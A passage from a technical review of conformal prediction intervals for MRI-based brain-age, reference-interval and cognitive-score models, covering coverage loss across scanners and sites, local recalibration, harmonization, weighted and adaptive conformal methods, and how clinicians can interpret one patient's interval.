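| Quantile network, spaceflight study | 2.94 years (median) | 3.33 years (median) | 85% |
| Gaussian process, spaceflight study | 4.04 to 5.20 years | 6.03 years | 73% to 84% |
| Dropped network, spaceflight study | 2.67 years | 11.1 years | 31% |
| Cognitive decline, ADNI and OASIS-3 | 42% of variance explained | 18% of variance explained | 83% |

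The 31% is probably too high, because much of that network's error was bias. If its errors had kept their original spread, a bias of 8 years would have reduced coverage to about 23%.

The estimated loss of coverage for cognitive decline is modest, even though that row compares the best result within a study with the worst result across studies. The models explained less than half of the variance to begin with, so their intervals were wide. Losing more than half of that explained variance makes the errors only about 19% larger.

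### Coverage measured directly

The quantile network of Ernsting and colleagues had close to its intended coverage at German centres left out of training, but it did so in only one of three outside cohorts. The German centres used identical scanners, so the results there show how well the intervals work for new people but not for new equipment.

Gustafsson, Danelljan and Schön (2023), in *How Reliable is Your Regression Model's Uncertainty Under Real-World Distribution Shifts?*, compared five methods on several kinds of images, including medical ones. The methods were conformal prediction with absolute errors, quantile regression, a network that outputs a mean and a variance, and ensembles with and without variances. They first calibrated every method to exactly 90% coverage on validation images. The test images then gave these results:

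| Task | Difference between calibration and test images | Coverage of 90% intervals |
|---|---|---|
| Tumour area in slices of brain MRI | Different patients from one collection | 82% to 89% |
| Volume of the heart's left ventricle | Contracted hearts, then filled hearts | 60% to 80% |
| Area of skin lesions | Austria, then Australia | at most about 82% |
| Area of cell nuclei in tissue samples | Different hospitals and staining | mostly 55% to 70% |

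The brain result is the best of the four, but it's weak evidence about a new hospital because the patients came from the same collection. Slices from one scan also aren't independent, so the shortfall could partly reflect an unlucky set of calibration patients.

Random splits hide this kind of coverage loss. Barber and colleagues predicted electricity transfers between two Australian states from 3,444 records. With the records in time order, 90% conformal intervals covered 85.2% of the true values, compared with 89.9% when the records were shuffled. A random split of pooled scans mixes sites and scanners in the same way.

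### Whether the intervals widen on unfamiliar scans

An interval that became wider on unfamiliar scans could keep its coverage despite larger errors. Conformal prediction with absolute errors can't do this, because it gives every scan the same width. Quantile regression can vary the width, but the pinball loss doesn't train it to widen intervals for scans unlike the training data. Ensembles and dropout are more promising, since their models' predictions may differ more on an unfamiliar scan. *Evolution of deep learning for structural magnetic resonance imaging analysis*, a review of Alzheimer's research, says only that epistemic uncertainty may increase under distribution shift, and advises reassessing it on external data.

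The evidence suggests that any widening of the intervals is usually too small to maintain coverage. Gustafsson and colleagues trained an ensemble that also predicted variances to count cells in artificial images containing 50 to 150 cells. On images with 1 to 200 cells, its calibrated 90% intervals covered only about 59% of the true counts. Coverage fell each time they extended the range.

In *SteelAgent* (2026), a study of steel strength, the coverage of conformalized quantile regression intervals ranged from 37.6% to 91.0% across several tests, while their average width varied only from 357 to 412 megapascals. Coverage was lowest in the test that held out an entire data source.

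The Dutch brain-age study suggests why this happens. If a scanner makes the cortex look thinner, a 60-year-old's scan may resemble an ordinary scan of a 68-year-old. The training data contain many scans like that, so the models in an ensemble can all predict nearly the same wrong age. Intervals are more likely to widen when a scan is unlike any in the training data.

### Detecting a shift

A new site can check brain-age intervals right away, because each person's true age is known on the day of the scan. The site scans healthy volunteers and counts how many of their ages fall outside the intervals. With 30 volunteers and 90% coverage, three misses are expected, and the chance of seven or more is only 2.6%. If a bias has reduced coverage to 74%, that chance rises to 71%.

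The errors are more informative than a count of misses. If they have a standard deviation of 4 years, the mean error of 30 volunteers has a standard error of 0.7 years, so a bias of 4 years is more than five standard errors from zero. The standard deviation should be checked too, because extra noise can lower coverage without changing the mean. Since models underestimate the ages of older people, the volunteers' errors should be compared with those of people of similar ages in the calibration set.

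The volunteers have to be healthy because a disease can look like a scanner bias. In the Dutch study, the model overestimated the ages of patients with depression or anxiety by 10.9 years. It also overestimated the ages of healthy volunteers by 8.2 years, so without them the full 10.9 years might have been mistaken for an effect of illness.

Repeat scans on the same machine can't replace this audit, because a constant bias affects both scans equally and they still agree. The network that the spaceflight study dropped had a test-retest reliability of 0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement.

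If the model predicts a cognitive score two years ahead, the same audit takes two years, and until then only the inputs can be checked. One common check is to train a second model to distinguish the new scans from the calibration scans. If it succeeds, the scans have changed in some way, but the change may not affect the predictions. *SteelAgent* recommends tracking coverage as outcomes arrive, but notes that a drop in coverage doesn't identify the type of shift.

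A more selective approach is to withhold the interval when a scan looks unfamiliar. Gustafsson and colleagues compared the features that a network extracted from each new image with those of its training images. They set the threshold so that 95% of validation images passed. The method did well compared with others, but on many data sets the intervals for the images that passed still covered too few true values.

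A test on the scans alone cannot detect a change that doesn't affect them. If a clinic adopts a new version of a memory test, the distribution of its scans stays the same, so collecting more scans won't reveal the change. A change in the mix of outcomes is also easy to miss. Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025), in *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, found that changing only the proportions of the diagnoses was enough to break coverage, and they warn that such changes are harder to observe than changes in the images.

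If people with the same outcome have the same kinds of scans in a new population as in the old one, the scans can reveal a change in the mix of outcomes. *Conformal Prediction with Stable Measurement Mechanisms* uses this assumption to adapt intervals without outcomes from the new population. On air-quality data, the method improved coverage when the researchers created the shift themselves, but coverage was still far too low when they moved from spring to autumn or from one year to the next. A clinic can't test the assumption from its scans alone, so it also needs to check its records for changes in test versions, diagnostic criteria and referral patterns.

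## Recalibrating intervals for a new site

A hospital whose intervals have lost coverage doesn't have to retrain the base model. The conformal guarantee relies only on how the new person's score ranks among the scores of the calibration people. Any model can produce these scores, as long as it is fixed before anyone uses the calibration data. If the calibration people and the new person come from the same hospital and are exchangeable, the guarantee holds at that hospital, even if everyone in the training set was scanned on a different scanner.

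Mehrtens and colleagues showed this with a classifier of tissue images from three clinics. Its coverage fell short on images from two other clinics, but recalibrating on 1,000 of the new images restored it. They warn that recalibrating at every site could be a very large burden, so it is important to know the smallest number of local people needed.

The corrected interval also depends on whether both limits move by the same amount or each is calibrated separately. The earlier scanner makes every brain look 4 years older, and the model has raw limits of ±6.6 years and errors with a standard deviation of 4 years. Someone with a predicted age of 70 therefore has raw limits of 63.4 to 76.6. With a large local calibration set, the usual score from conformalized quantile regression, which moves both limits outward by the same amount, gives 60.9 to 79.1. Calibrating each limit separately gives 59.4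 to 72.6. Both intervals have 90% coverage, but the second is 5 years narrower because its upper limit has moved inward. People outside the second interval are equally likely to be above or below it, whereas nearly everyone outside the first is younger than its lower limit.

### Moving a reference interval to a new scanner

In *Calibration of MRI-based reference intervals to new samples*, Chen, Seidlitz and colleagues (2026) use separate corrections in their ReForm method. Their model predicts a brain measurement from age and sex, whereas a brain-age model predicts age from a scan. The same mathematics applies to both because the ranking argument works for any inputs and any target.

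The measurement is the thickness of the right entorhinal cortex, a region that thins early in Alzheimer's disease. The steps are:

1. Take published lower and upper limits for each age and sex.
2. For each of n healthy local people, calculate how far their thickness is below the lower limit and how far it is above the upper limit. Both numbers are negative for someone well inside.
3. Sort each set of numbers separately and take the value at rank ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α/2)⌉.
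4. Move the lower limit down by the first value and the upper limit up by the second. A negative value moves the limit inward.

The local hospital needs only the published limits, not the scans behind them, which avoids sharing patients' data.

The paper gives the level in step 3 as 1 − α/2 in one place and 1 − α in another. The guarantee requires 1 − α/2, because at most α/2 of people may fall outside each end of the interval. With 1 − α on each side, a 95% interval could leave 10% of people outside. The experiments must have used 1 − α/2, since about 5% of people were outside.

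ReForm moves each limit by the same amount for everyone. If a new scanner makes the cortex look thinner in old people but not in young ones, the intervals will have the right coverage on average but miss too many people at some ages.

#### Three experiments

Chen and colleagues tested the method on 488 cognitively normal people from OASIS, an American study of ageing, whose scanners had a field strength of 3.0 tesla (T). They took the original limits from three different sources:

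- 1,032 people in an Italian study, ARWiBo, scanned at 1.0 T.
- 100 other OASIS participants, scanned at 1.5 T.
- 2,823 people from 22 American sites, scanned at 3.0 T.

They drew between 20 and 400 people from OASIS for calibration and tested the intervals on the rest, repeating this 1,000 times for every combination of sample sizes.

Of the healthy OASIS people, 54% fell outside the 95% limits from the 1.0 T scans. Recalibrating on 40 local people reduced this to 4.2%. Fitting a new model to the same 40 people, which laboratory guidelines recommend when a reference interval fails, left 10.4% outside. These figures are medians over the repetitions.

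The 4.2% was predictable, because the calibration and test people came from random splits of one group. The repetitions resample the same 488 people, so the paper's significance tests deserve little weight. The experiments are more informative about the competing methods, which have no coverage guarantee, and about how much the result depends on which 40 people a hospital recruits. In half of the repetitions, between 2.2% and 6.5% of people fell outside their intervals. In theory, about one in twelve hospitals that calibrated on 40 people would have more than 10% of people outside its "95%" intervals. With 80 people, this falls to about one in 28.

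### Why 99% intervals need about 200 people

With 40 local people, the 99% intervals left 4.0% outside, four times the target and almost the same share as the 95% intervals. This happened because the rank in step 3 is 41 × 0.995 for a 99% interval, which rounds up to 41, but there are only 40 people. The correction should therefore be infinite, and the software uses the largest available value instead.

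A new person has a 1 in 41 chance of being more extreme than all 40 calibration people on a given side. With two sides, 2/41 or 4.9% of people fall outside the interval on average. The median is lower, at 4.2%, because a few unlucky calibration sets raise the average. The 95% interval also uses the largest value on each side, since 41 × 0.975 rounds up to 40, so with 40 calibration people a "99%" interval is the same as a 95% interval.

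The table shows the average share of people who fall outside their prediction intervals for several calibration sizes. An asterisk marks cases where the correct limits are infinite and the largest value replaces them.

| Local people | 90% interval | 95% interval | 99% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9.5% | 9.5%* | 9.5%* |
| 40 | 9.8% | 4.9% | 4.9%* |
| 80 | 9.9% | 4.9% | 2.5%* |
| 120 | 9.9% | 5.0% | 1.7%* |
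| 200 | 10.0% | 5.0% | 1.0% |
| 300 | 10.0% | 4.7% | 0.7% |
| 400 | 10.0% | 5.0% | 1.0% |

Correcting the lower and upper limits separately requires at least 19 people for 90% intervals, 39 for 95% and 199 for 99%. Chen and colleagues recommend about 40 people for 90% intervals, 80 for 95% and at least 120 for 99%. Their figures for 90% and 95% are about twice the minimum, which is a sensible margin, but 120 people are too few for 99%. With 120, the intervals miss the true value 1.7 times as often as they should, and one badly processed scan can set a limit for everyone. Chen and colleagues do advise caution with 99% intervals.

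They also found that ReForm was slightly too cautious with 300 people and suggest rounding as a possible reason. The table supports this. For a 99% interval, 301 × 0.995 = 299.5 rounds up to 300, so the largest value again sets each limit, and only 2/301 or 0.7% of people fall outside, rather than 1%.

### Harmonization and site-effect models

Harmonization adjusts the measurements instead of the limits. The widely used ComBat method estimates how much each site shifts a measurement's average and changes its spread, then removes both effects. Suppose the measurement at a certain age averages 3.0 mm with a standard deviation of 0.30 mm in the reference data, but 3.2 mm and 0.36 mm at the new site. A local measurement of 3.56 mm is one standard deviation above the local average, so it becomes 3.30 mm, which is then compared with the reference limits.

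ComBat-GAM allows the average to change with age along a curve, and ComBatLS also allows the spread to depend on age and sex. In *ComBatLS*, Gardner, Shinohara and colleagues (2025) simulated sites with different proportions of men and women and measured the errors in people's centile scores. ComBatLS had smaller errors than the older versions for nearly all of the 208 brain measurements, but the older versions did better on a few measures of cortical thickness.

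A site-effect model doesn't change the measurements. It adds a term for each site to the model that produces the interval limits. Chen and colleagues used GAMLSS, a regression method that models the average, spread and shape of a distribution. With data from many sites, GAMLSS can treat a new site's effect as a random draw from the distribution of effects at the other sites. This pulls the estimate for a small site towards the average.

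The table compares these methods with ReForm by the median share of healthy people outside.

| Source of the original limits | Interval | Local people | Alternative | Outside with alternative | Outside with ReForm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 T, another study | 95% | 40 | Refitting | 10.4% | 4.2% |
| 1.0 T, another study | 95% | 400 | Refitting | 5.7% | 4.5% |
| 1.0 T, another study | 99% | 160 | Refitting | 1.5% | 0.9% |
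| 1.0 T, another study | 90% | 120 | ComBatLS | 12.0% | 9.8% |
| 1.5 T, same study | 95% | 400 | ComBatLS | 8.0% | 4.5% |
| 1.5 T, same study | 99% | 400 | ComBatLS | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| 3.0 T, 22 sites | 99% | 20 | Site-effect model | 1.3% | 8.1% |

ComBatLS greatly improved the 1.0 T limits but hardly improved the 1.5 T limits, which came from the same study and were already closer to correct. With the 1.5 T limits, 3.4% of people fell outside the 99% interval with or without ComBatLS. Chen and colleagues suggest that harmonization corrects the average and spread of the distribution but not its tails, which determine where a 99% limit should be. ComBat-GAM did better with a larger reference set, leaving 12.8% of people outside a 90% interval with 200 reference people and 10.4% with about 1,030. ReForm's coverage doesn't depend on the reference set, although a poor reference model makes its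 intervals wider.

With 20 local people, the site-effect model clearly performed best at the 99% level. It estimates the shape of the tails from thousands of people elsewhere and uses the 20 only to estimate the site's shift and change in spread, whereas ReForm estimates each limit from the most extreme of the 20. But this was an easy test for a site-effect model, because the unadjusted 99% limits from the 22 sites already left only 1.1% outside.

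The same idea works for brain age. Suppose 10 healthy local volunteers have a mean error of +4 years, and the standard deviation of the errors is still 4 years. Subtracting 4 from every prediction and using a margin of 1.645 × 4 × √(1 + 1/10) = 6.9 years gives 90% coverage. So few volunteers are enough only because we assume the spread hasn't changed. If the new scanner has raised the standard deviation to 6 years, coverage is only about 73%, and 10 people are too few to estimate the spread well.

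#### Harmonizing before recalibrating

Chen and colleagues warn that harmonizing and then recalibrating on the same people invalidates the guarantee. Those people influenced the harmonization and a new person did not, so the new person is no longer exchangeable with them. A hospital with 120 local people could instead use 40 to estimate the site's shift and spread, and the other 80 to calibrate. The guarantee then holds because the harmonization is fixed before calibration, like any other part of the base model. The limits from a site-effect model can be corrected in the same way.

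#### What the correction did for patients

Limits that are too wide also do harm, because they miss patients. The unadjusted 95% limits from the 22 sites left only 7 of 288 healthy people outside in one repetition (2.4%), and they flagged only 17 of 199 patients with Alzheimer's disease (8.5%). After recalibration on 200 healthy local people, ReForm flagged a median of 20.6% of the patients and the site-effect model flagged 20.1%. With 90% intervals, the figures were 29.6% and 25.6%, compared with 14.1% for the unadjusted limits. Chen and colleagues think the site-effect model flagged fewer patients because its lower limit, the one that matters for a disease that thins the cortex, was slightly too low.

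### When no local true values are available

A clinic that wants to predict memory scores two years ahead has scans on the first day but no outcomes. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, showed how to use those scans to reweight the original calibration people. Each calibration person i gets a weight w(Xᵢ), which says how much more common scans like theirs are at the new site than in the calibration data. For a newcomer with scan x, person i's share is

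pᵢ = w(Xᵢ) / (w(X₁) + … + w(Xₙ) + w(x)).

The newcomer's share is w(x) divided by the same total, and the method treats the newcomer's score as infinite. The correction q̂ is the smallest score at which the shares of everyone with that score or lower add up to at least 1 − α. If all the weights are equal, this is the ordinary conformal procedure.

Besides correct weights, the guarantee requires that people with the same scan have the same distribution of outcomes at both sites, and that every kind of scan at the new site could also occur in the calibration data.

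#### A small example

Suppose 20 of the 100 people in the calibration set have a small hippocampus, compared with 60% of the patients at a memory clinic, and the sites differ in no other way. Each person in the calibration set with a small hippocampus gets a weight of 0.6/0.2 = 3, and everyone else in the set gets 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, so the 100 weights add up to 100.

The ten largest errors in the predicted memory scores are 14, 13, 12, 11, 10, 9.5, 9, 8.6, 8.3 and 8 points. The ordinary 90% correction is the 91st smallest error, which is 8 points. Suppose the people with errors of 14, 13 and 11 have a small hippocampus, and the person with an error of 12 does not. For a new patient with a small hippocampus, the total weight is 103, and q̂ is the smallest error with at least 92.7, or 90%, of that weight at or below it. The three errors above 11 have a combined weight of 6.5. Subtracting this and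 the patient's own weight of 3 from the total leaves 93.5, so 11 is large enough. An error of 10 would leave only 90.5. The patient's margin is therefore 11 points instead of 8.

Reweighting makes the correction less precise because it relies more heavily on some people than on others. A common approximation for the effective sample size is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. Here it is 100² / (20 × 9 + 80 × 0.25) = 50, so the 100 calibration people give about as much precision as 50 equally weighted people. The standard deviation of the true coverage across calibration sets rises from about 3 percentage points to about 4. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) proves that this kind of loss of precision comes from the shift itself, so a better algorithm cannot remove it.

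#### Estimating the weights

In practice the weights are unknown. Tibshirani and colleagues train a classifier to tell new-site scans from calibration scans. If it gives a scan a probability p of coming from the new site, the scan's weight is p/(1 − p). The two groups need not be the same size, because a size difference only multiplies all the weights by a constant, which cancels out.

"Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift" tested weighted intervals on 1,503 measurements of noise from aircraft wings, with five features and an artificial shift. Ordinary 90% intervals covered 82.2% of the shifted test cases. Weighting raised this to 90.8% with the true weights and 91.0% with estimated ones. Coverage of the weighted intervals varied more from trial to trial than coverage of ordinary intervals without a shift, and the increase was almost exactly what would be expected from the effective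 sample size.

Brain images have far more than five features. Lambert, Forbes and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Conformal Volume Estimation in 3D Medical Images*, reduced each MRI scan to 64 numbers from the second-to-last layer of a network that outlines brain tumours. Of the people in their calibration set, 30% had glioblastoma and the rest had meningioma, but in the shifted test set 82% had glioblastoma. The table shows the results for 90% intervals around the volumes of three parts of the tumour.

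| Part of the tumour | Coverage, unweighted | Coverage, weighted | Width, unweighted | Width, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dead tissue | 80.2% | 88.9% | 6.2 mL | 12.4 mL |
| Swelling | 80.6% | 85.5% | 26.2 mL | 32.9 mL |
| Tissue that takes up contrast agent | 81.3% | 86.2% | 7.0 mL | 8.6 mL |

Weighting recovered between half and nine tenths of the lost coverage. The test suited the method because Lambert and colleagues created the shift by changing the mix of two tumour types that were both well represented in the calibration data. They warn that the method can handle only moderate shifts.

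Alijani, Aghaee Meibodi and Najjaran (2026), in *Quantifying Volumetric Risk*, tried a more realistic shift, with 66 calibration people and 73 test people from different institutions. For the swelling around the tumour, ordinary intervals covered 57 of the 73 people (78%) and weighted intervals covered 63 (86%). A version with separate corrections for the two limits and an extra safety margin covered 66 (90%). These differences are weak evidence because they amount to only a few people in a single split. The weighted intervals covered more people than the ordinary ones despite being narrower on average, which is possible only if the correction varied helpfully between people. That would need confirmation on more data.

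#### Why weighting fails when scans reveal their scanner

If a classifier can recognize the scanner, it gives every calibration scan a probability near 0 and every new scan a probability near 1. Tibshirani and colleagues kept the probabilities from one of their classifiers between 0.01 and 0.99 to avoid infinite weights, and Lambert and colleagues did the same. At these limits, each person in the calibration set has a weight of 1/99 and the new person has a weight of 99. With 1,000 people in the calibration set, the new person has 91% of the total weight, so the 90% interval is infinite. A finite interval would require about 88,000 people in the calibration set.

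If software leaves the new person's weight out of the total, it hides this problem. The calibration people then all have the same tiny weight, so the software returns the ordinary interval, with no correction for the shift.

In *Image-encoded biological and non-biological variables may be used as shortcuts*, a multi-site study, a network identified the site of a brain scan with 85% accuracy. Harmonizing image brightness did not lower this figure. Accuracy was 54% when the network received only maps of how much software had to stretch or shrink each part of the brain to fit a template.

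A new scanner usually changes the relation between the scan and the target, and even perfect weights don't correct for that. In the earlier example, a 60-year-old's scan looks like a 68-year-old's, so the weighting favors people in the calibration set who really are about 68. The model's errors for those people are normal, so the interval stays 8 years too high.

Wang and Goel (2026), in *Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts*, offer a partial remedy for extreme weights. They limit the weights while estimating them and raise the nominal level to offset the resulting bias, which they estimate as 1 minus the average limited weight in the calibration data. In the memory clinic example, limiting the weights to 2 gives an average of 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.8 and a bias of 0.2. This is too large to offset, because the level of a 90% interval can rise by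 at most 0.1. Limiting the weights to 2.8 gives a bias of 0.04. An average close to zero is also a warning that most people at the new site have no counterparts in the calibration data.

Weights based on a few known variables are safer than weights based on images. Tibshirani and colleagues describe a hospital that tells another only what fraction of its patients have a certain characteristic, such as being female. If patients with the same characteristic are alike at both hospitals, that fraction is enough to calculate the weights. In brain age prediction, the corresponding variable is age, which is also the target. According to Angelopoulos and colleagues, Podkopaev and Ramdas developed a version of weighted conformal prediction for changes in the mix of outcomes. Both approaches assume that the scanners produce the same kinds of images.

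### Adjusting intervals as patients arrive

A local calibration set becomes outdated when the hospital updates its software or starts to see different patients. Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the level after every outcome:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ).

Here errₜ is 1 if the latest interval missed and 0 if it did not, α is the target share of misses, and γ is the step size. With α = 0.10 and their step size of 0.005, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.0045, which makes the next interval wider. A success raises it by 0.0005. αₜ is stable when there are nine successes for every miss.

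The share of misses approaches 10% over time, however the data change. After T people, the share differs from the target by at most (max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + γ)/(Tγ), where α₁ is the starting level and γ is the step size. With these settings, the limit is 181/T, or 18 percentage points after 1,000 people and 1.8 points after 10,000. A step size of 0.05 reduces the limit to 1.9 points after 1,000 people but makes the interval widths fluctuate more. The guarantee applies only to the average over time, so a method could satisfy it with intervals that are much too wide in one year and much too narrow in the next.

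Suppose a software update adds the 4-year bias from earlier, and coverage drops from 90% to 74%. With a large set of old calibration scores and a step size of 0.005, coverage would recover to about 88% on average after 200 people. Recalibrating on 40 new people would be faster, but the hospital would have to notice the change first.

*Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022) extends the method to adapt when the size of the shift changes. It also gives a guarantee for shorter periods, and researchers don't need to know the size of the shift beforehand.

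Gibbs and Candès tested their method on stock prices, where each outcome is known the next day, but results from follow-up scans and memory tests take much longer. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (El Halabi and Brandt, 2026) shows that a delay splits the procedure into separate sequences that are updated in turn. If a clinic sees five patients a week and the outcome takes two years, there are 520 sequences, each updated once every two years. After ten years, no sequence's level could have fallen by more than about 0.02. Online adjustment is therefore practical for targets such as age, which the clinic knows on the day of the scan, but not for two-year predictions.

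For brain age models, the updates should use only healthy people. If a clinic included its patients, the method would widen the intervals until only 10% of patients fell outside them, which would hide the effect of disease that the clinic is looking for.

### Choosing a method by the number of local people

The recalibration sample should consist of people whose true values are known and who resemble the people the intervals are for. For brain age or a reference interval, these should be healthy people in the same age range as future patients. For a predicted outcome, they should be a random sample of the clinic's patients. All need scans from the current scanner, with the current settings and software.

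| Local people | What to do |
|---|---|
| None | If only the mix of people has changed, weight the old calibration set by a few known variables and report the effective sample size. If the scanner or the outcome measure has changed, do not report a coverage level. |
| 1 to 18 | Use a site-effect model if there is a reference from many sites. Otherwise, estimate the bias and state the assumption about the spread. |
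| 19 to 39 | Separate corrections can give 90% intervals, but true coverage may be well below 90%. Compare them with a site-effect model. |
| 40 to 79 | Use separate corrections for 90% intervals. 95% intervals are valid on average but depend on the most extreme person on each side. |
| 80 to 198 | Use separate corrections for 90% and 95% intervals. For 99%, use a site-effect model. |
| 199 or more | 99% intervals are now possible, though 400 people make them much less sensitive to a single bad scan. With several hundred people, adjust the model on some, calibrate on others and keep the rest for testing. |

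For brain age, a hospital with no local participants can usually leave the first row within weeks, because scanning 40 healthy volunteers of known age is enough to calibrate a 90% interval. For a two-year outcome, it has to wait until participants have been followed for two years, and if it replaces the scanner in the meantime, it has to start collecting participants again.

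## Reading an interval for one person

Even when a hospital's intervals have the right coverage, a clinician still has to interpret each patient's interval. How to do so depends on whether the true value is already known. If the interval is for a memory score two years ahead, the clinician has to plan without knowing the score. If it is for brain age, the clinician already knows the patient's age and wants to know whether the brain is unusual for it.

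### What the 90% refers to

Suppose a patient's 90% conformal interval for a future memory score is 21 to 27 out of 30. The guarantee is that if researchers repeatedly drew a calibration set and a new patient and computed an interval each time, at least 90% of the intervals would contain the patient's score. It does not imply that this particular patient has a 90% chance of scoring between 21 and 27. In *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) note that applied papers sometimes call such results "personalized". They compare this to the common mistake of applying a confidence interval's stated 95% to the one interval at hand.

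The difference matters when the clinician knows something more about the patient. In an earlier example, a single margin covered 92% of cognitively normal people and 69% of people with Alzheimer's disease. A clinician who knows only that the patient comes from this population can expect 90% coverage, but one who also knows that the patient has Alzheimer's disease should expect 69% from the same interval.

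The guarantee also averages over calibration sets, but a clinic has only one. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) therefore questions the guarantee's clinical relevance and recommends one that applies to the calibration set actually drawn, the kind that a higher rank gives.

### Deciding when the true value is unknown

An interval for a future score is useful if it helps the clinician choose what to do now. Suppose the choice is between yearly and six-monthly visits, and the clinician rates the possible results from 0 to 10:

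| | Score stays at 24 or above | Score falls below 24 |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly visits | 10 | 2 |
| Six-monthly visits | 8 | 7 |

A cautious clinician can find each option's worst result within the interval and choose the option whose worst result is better. For an interval of 25 to 29, the worst result is 10 with yearly visits and 8 with six-monthly visits, so yearly visits are better. For 21 to 27, the worst results are 2 with yearly visits and 7 with six-monthly visits, so six-monthly visits are better. Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues (2025), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction*, prove that this is the best rule for a risk-averse person who knows only that the intervals have the stated marginal coverage. With 90% intervals, at least 90% of patients on average get a result no worse than the one the clinician planned for.

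The more cautious choice can give a worse average result. If patients with an interval of 21 to 27 have a 20% chance of falling below 24, yearly visits have an average rating of 8.4 and six-monthly visits 7.8. Yearly visits are better on average unless that chance is above 29%. The interval alone does not give this chance because, as Hullman and colleagues point out, it does not show which of its values are more likely. A clinician who wants the best average result needs a full predicted distribution.

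The limits can also be used directly. Tassopoulou and colleagues, for example, base their risk score on the pessimistic end of the band. *A practical artificial intelligence framework for legal age estimation* uses the lower limit as a minimum age. It cites European protocols that, when experts examine several bones, take the highest of the minimum ages as the final one. This does little harm if each minimum is almost never too high, but the lower limit of a 90% interval with equal tails is above the true age for 5% of people. With three bones and independent errors, the highest of the three lower limits would be too high for 14%.

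#### Acting only on selected patients

Coverage can be much lower among the patients a clinic chooses to act on than among all its patients. Suppose a clinic computes 90% intervals for 1,000 patients and calls in the 50 whose whole interval is below 20. About 100 of the 1,000 intervals miss the true value. If 20 of these misses are among the 50 patients called in, coverage for that group is only 60%, although overall coverage is still 90%.

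Jin and Ren (2024), in *Confidence on the Focal*, cite a drug-discovery data set in which more than 30% of the promising-looking predictions were wrong, although the nominal error rate was 1%. In their own tests on intensive-care stays, ordinary intervals contained the true length of stay for too few of the patients selected by predicted stay under a limited budget. They propose calibrating each selected patient's interval only on people who would also have been selected in that patient's place.

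Mehrtens and colleagues criticize a similar practice in image classification, where some researchers trust only the predictions that conformal prediction has narrowed to a single diagnosis. Those predictions are often more accurate, but the coverage guarantee doesn't apply to them as a group. For the same reason, a clinician shouldn't assume that narrow intervals have at least 90% coverage.

### Testing whether a known value is unusual

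When the true value is known, checking whether it is outside the interval amounts to a statistical test. The hypothesis is that the person is exchangeable with the healthy people in the calibration set. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study this kind of test. For n calibration people, the p-value is

p = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as large as the person's) / (n + 1).

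Suppose the score is the absolute error in predicted age, and 30 of 999 healthy calibration people have an error at least as large as the patient's. The p-value is 31/1,000, or 0.031. A person's age is outside the 90% interval exactly when p is 0.10 or less, so this patient's age is outside the 90% and 95% intervals but inside the 99% interval.

The p-value means that about 3% of healthy people would have an error this large, not that the patient has a 3% chance of being healthy. A small p-value can also have causes other than disease. One healthy person in ten is outside a 90% interval by design, and a new scanner can raise that share. The youngest people in a sample often seem to have old brains because predictions shrink towards the average age. Head movement or a wrongly recorded date of birth can also make a brain seem old.

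### How often patients fall outside

To interpret a value outside the interval, a clinician needs to know how often such values occur in patients and in healthy people. Palma and colleagues trained their quantile model only on healthy volunteers, then applied it to people with mild cognitive impairment or Alzheimer's disease. The table shows where people's actual ages fell relative to their 90% intervals.

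| Diagnosis | People | Inside the interval | Below the lower limit (brain looks older) | Above the upper limit (brain looks younger) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy volunteers | 229 | 86% | 5% | 9% |
| Mild cognitive impairment | 387 | 68% | 24% | 8% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 180 | 64% | 28% | 8% |

The average interval width was similar in all three groups, so narrower intervals don't explain the lower coverage among patients. Coverage was lower entirely because a larger share of patients had brains that looked unusually old for their age. Unusually young-looking brains were about equally common in all three groups.

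#### From a flag to a probability of disease

Suppose a clinic flags everyone whose actual age is below the lower limit. The flag is 0.28/0.05 = 5.6 times as common in people with Alzheimer's disease as in healthy people. This number is the likelihood ratio. Multiplying the odds of disease before the scan by 5.6 gives the odds after a flag.

If 100 of 1,000 people have Alzheimer's disease and the rest are healthy, the clinic flags 28 of the 100 and 45 of the 900. Of the 73 people flagged, 28 have the disease, or 38%. The result depends heavily on how common the disease is among the people scanned:

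| Chance of disease before the scan | After a flag | Without a flag |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 5% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 38% | 8% |
| 50% | 85% | 43% |

Not being flagged is only slightly reassuring, because 72% of the people with Alzheimer's disease weren't flagged either. Which side of the interval a person falls on also matters. If the clinic flagged everyone outside the interval on either side, the likelihood ratio would be only 0.36/0.14 = 2.6, and a flag would raise a 10% chance of the disease to 22%.

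The figure of 5.6 is uncertain because 5% of 229 volunteers is only about 11 people. A 95% confidence interval for the ratio is roughly 3 to 11, so a 10% chance before the scan could become anything from 25% to 55%. Age may also have inflated the ratio. Palma and colleagues found that most of the flagged people were at the younger end of the sample, and the patients included more people of that age. The youngest quarter of the people with Alzheimer's disease were under 71.0, compared with under 72.3 for the volunteers. Comparing patients with volunteers of the same age would remove this effect.

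A scanner that makes brains look older would make the flag less informative. In the earlier example, a bias of 4 years raised the share of healthy people flagged from 5% to 26%. Under the same assumptions, the share of patients flagged would rise from 28% to about 66%. The likelihood ratio would be about 2.5, so a flag would raise a 10% chance of disease to 22% instead of 38%.

The comparison is also between people with a clear diagnosis and people chosen for being healthy, who are easier to tell apart than patients at a memory clinic. The flag hardly distinguishes Alzheimer's disease from mild cognitive impairment, since it picks out 28% of people with the first and 24% of people with the second, a likelihood ratio of only 1.2. Other methods also miss most patients. The recalibrated 95% reference intervals of Chen and colleagues flagged about a fifth of people with Alzheimer's disease.

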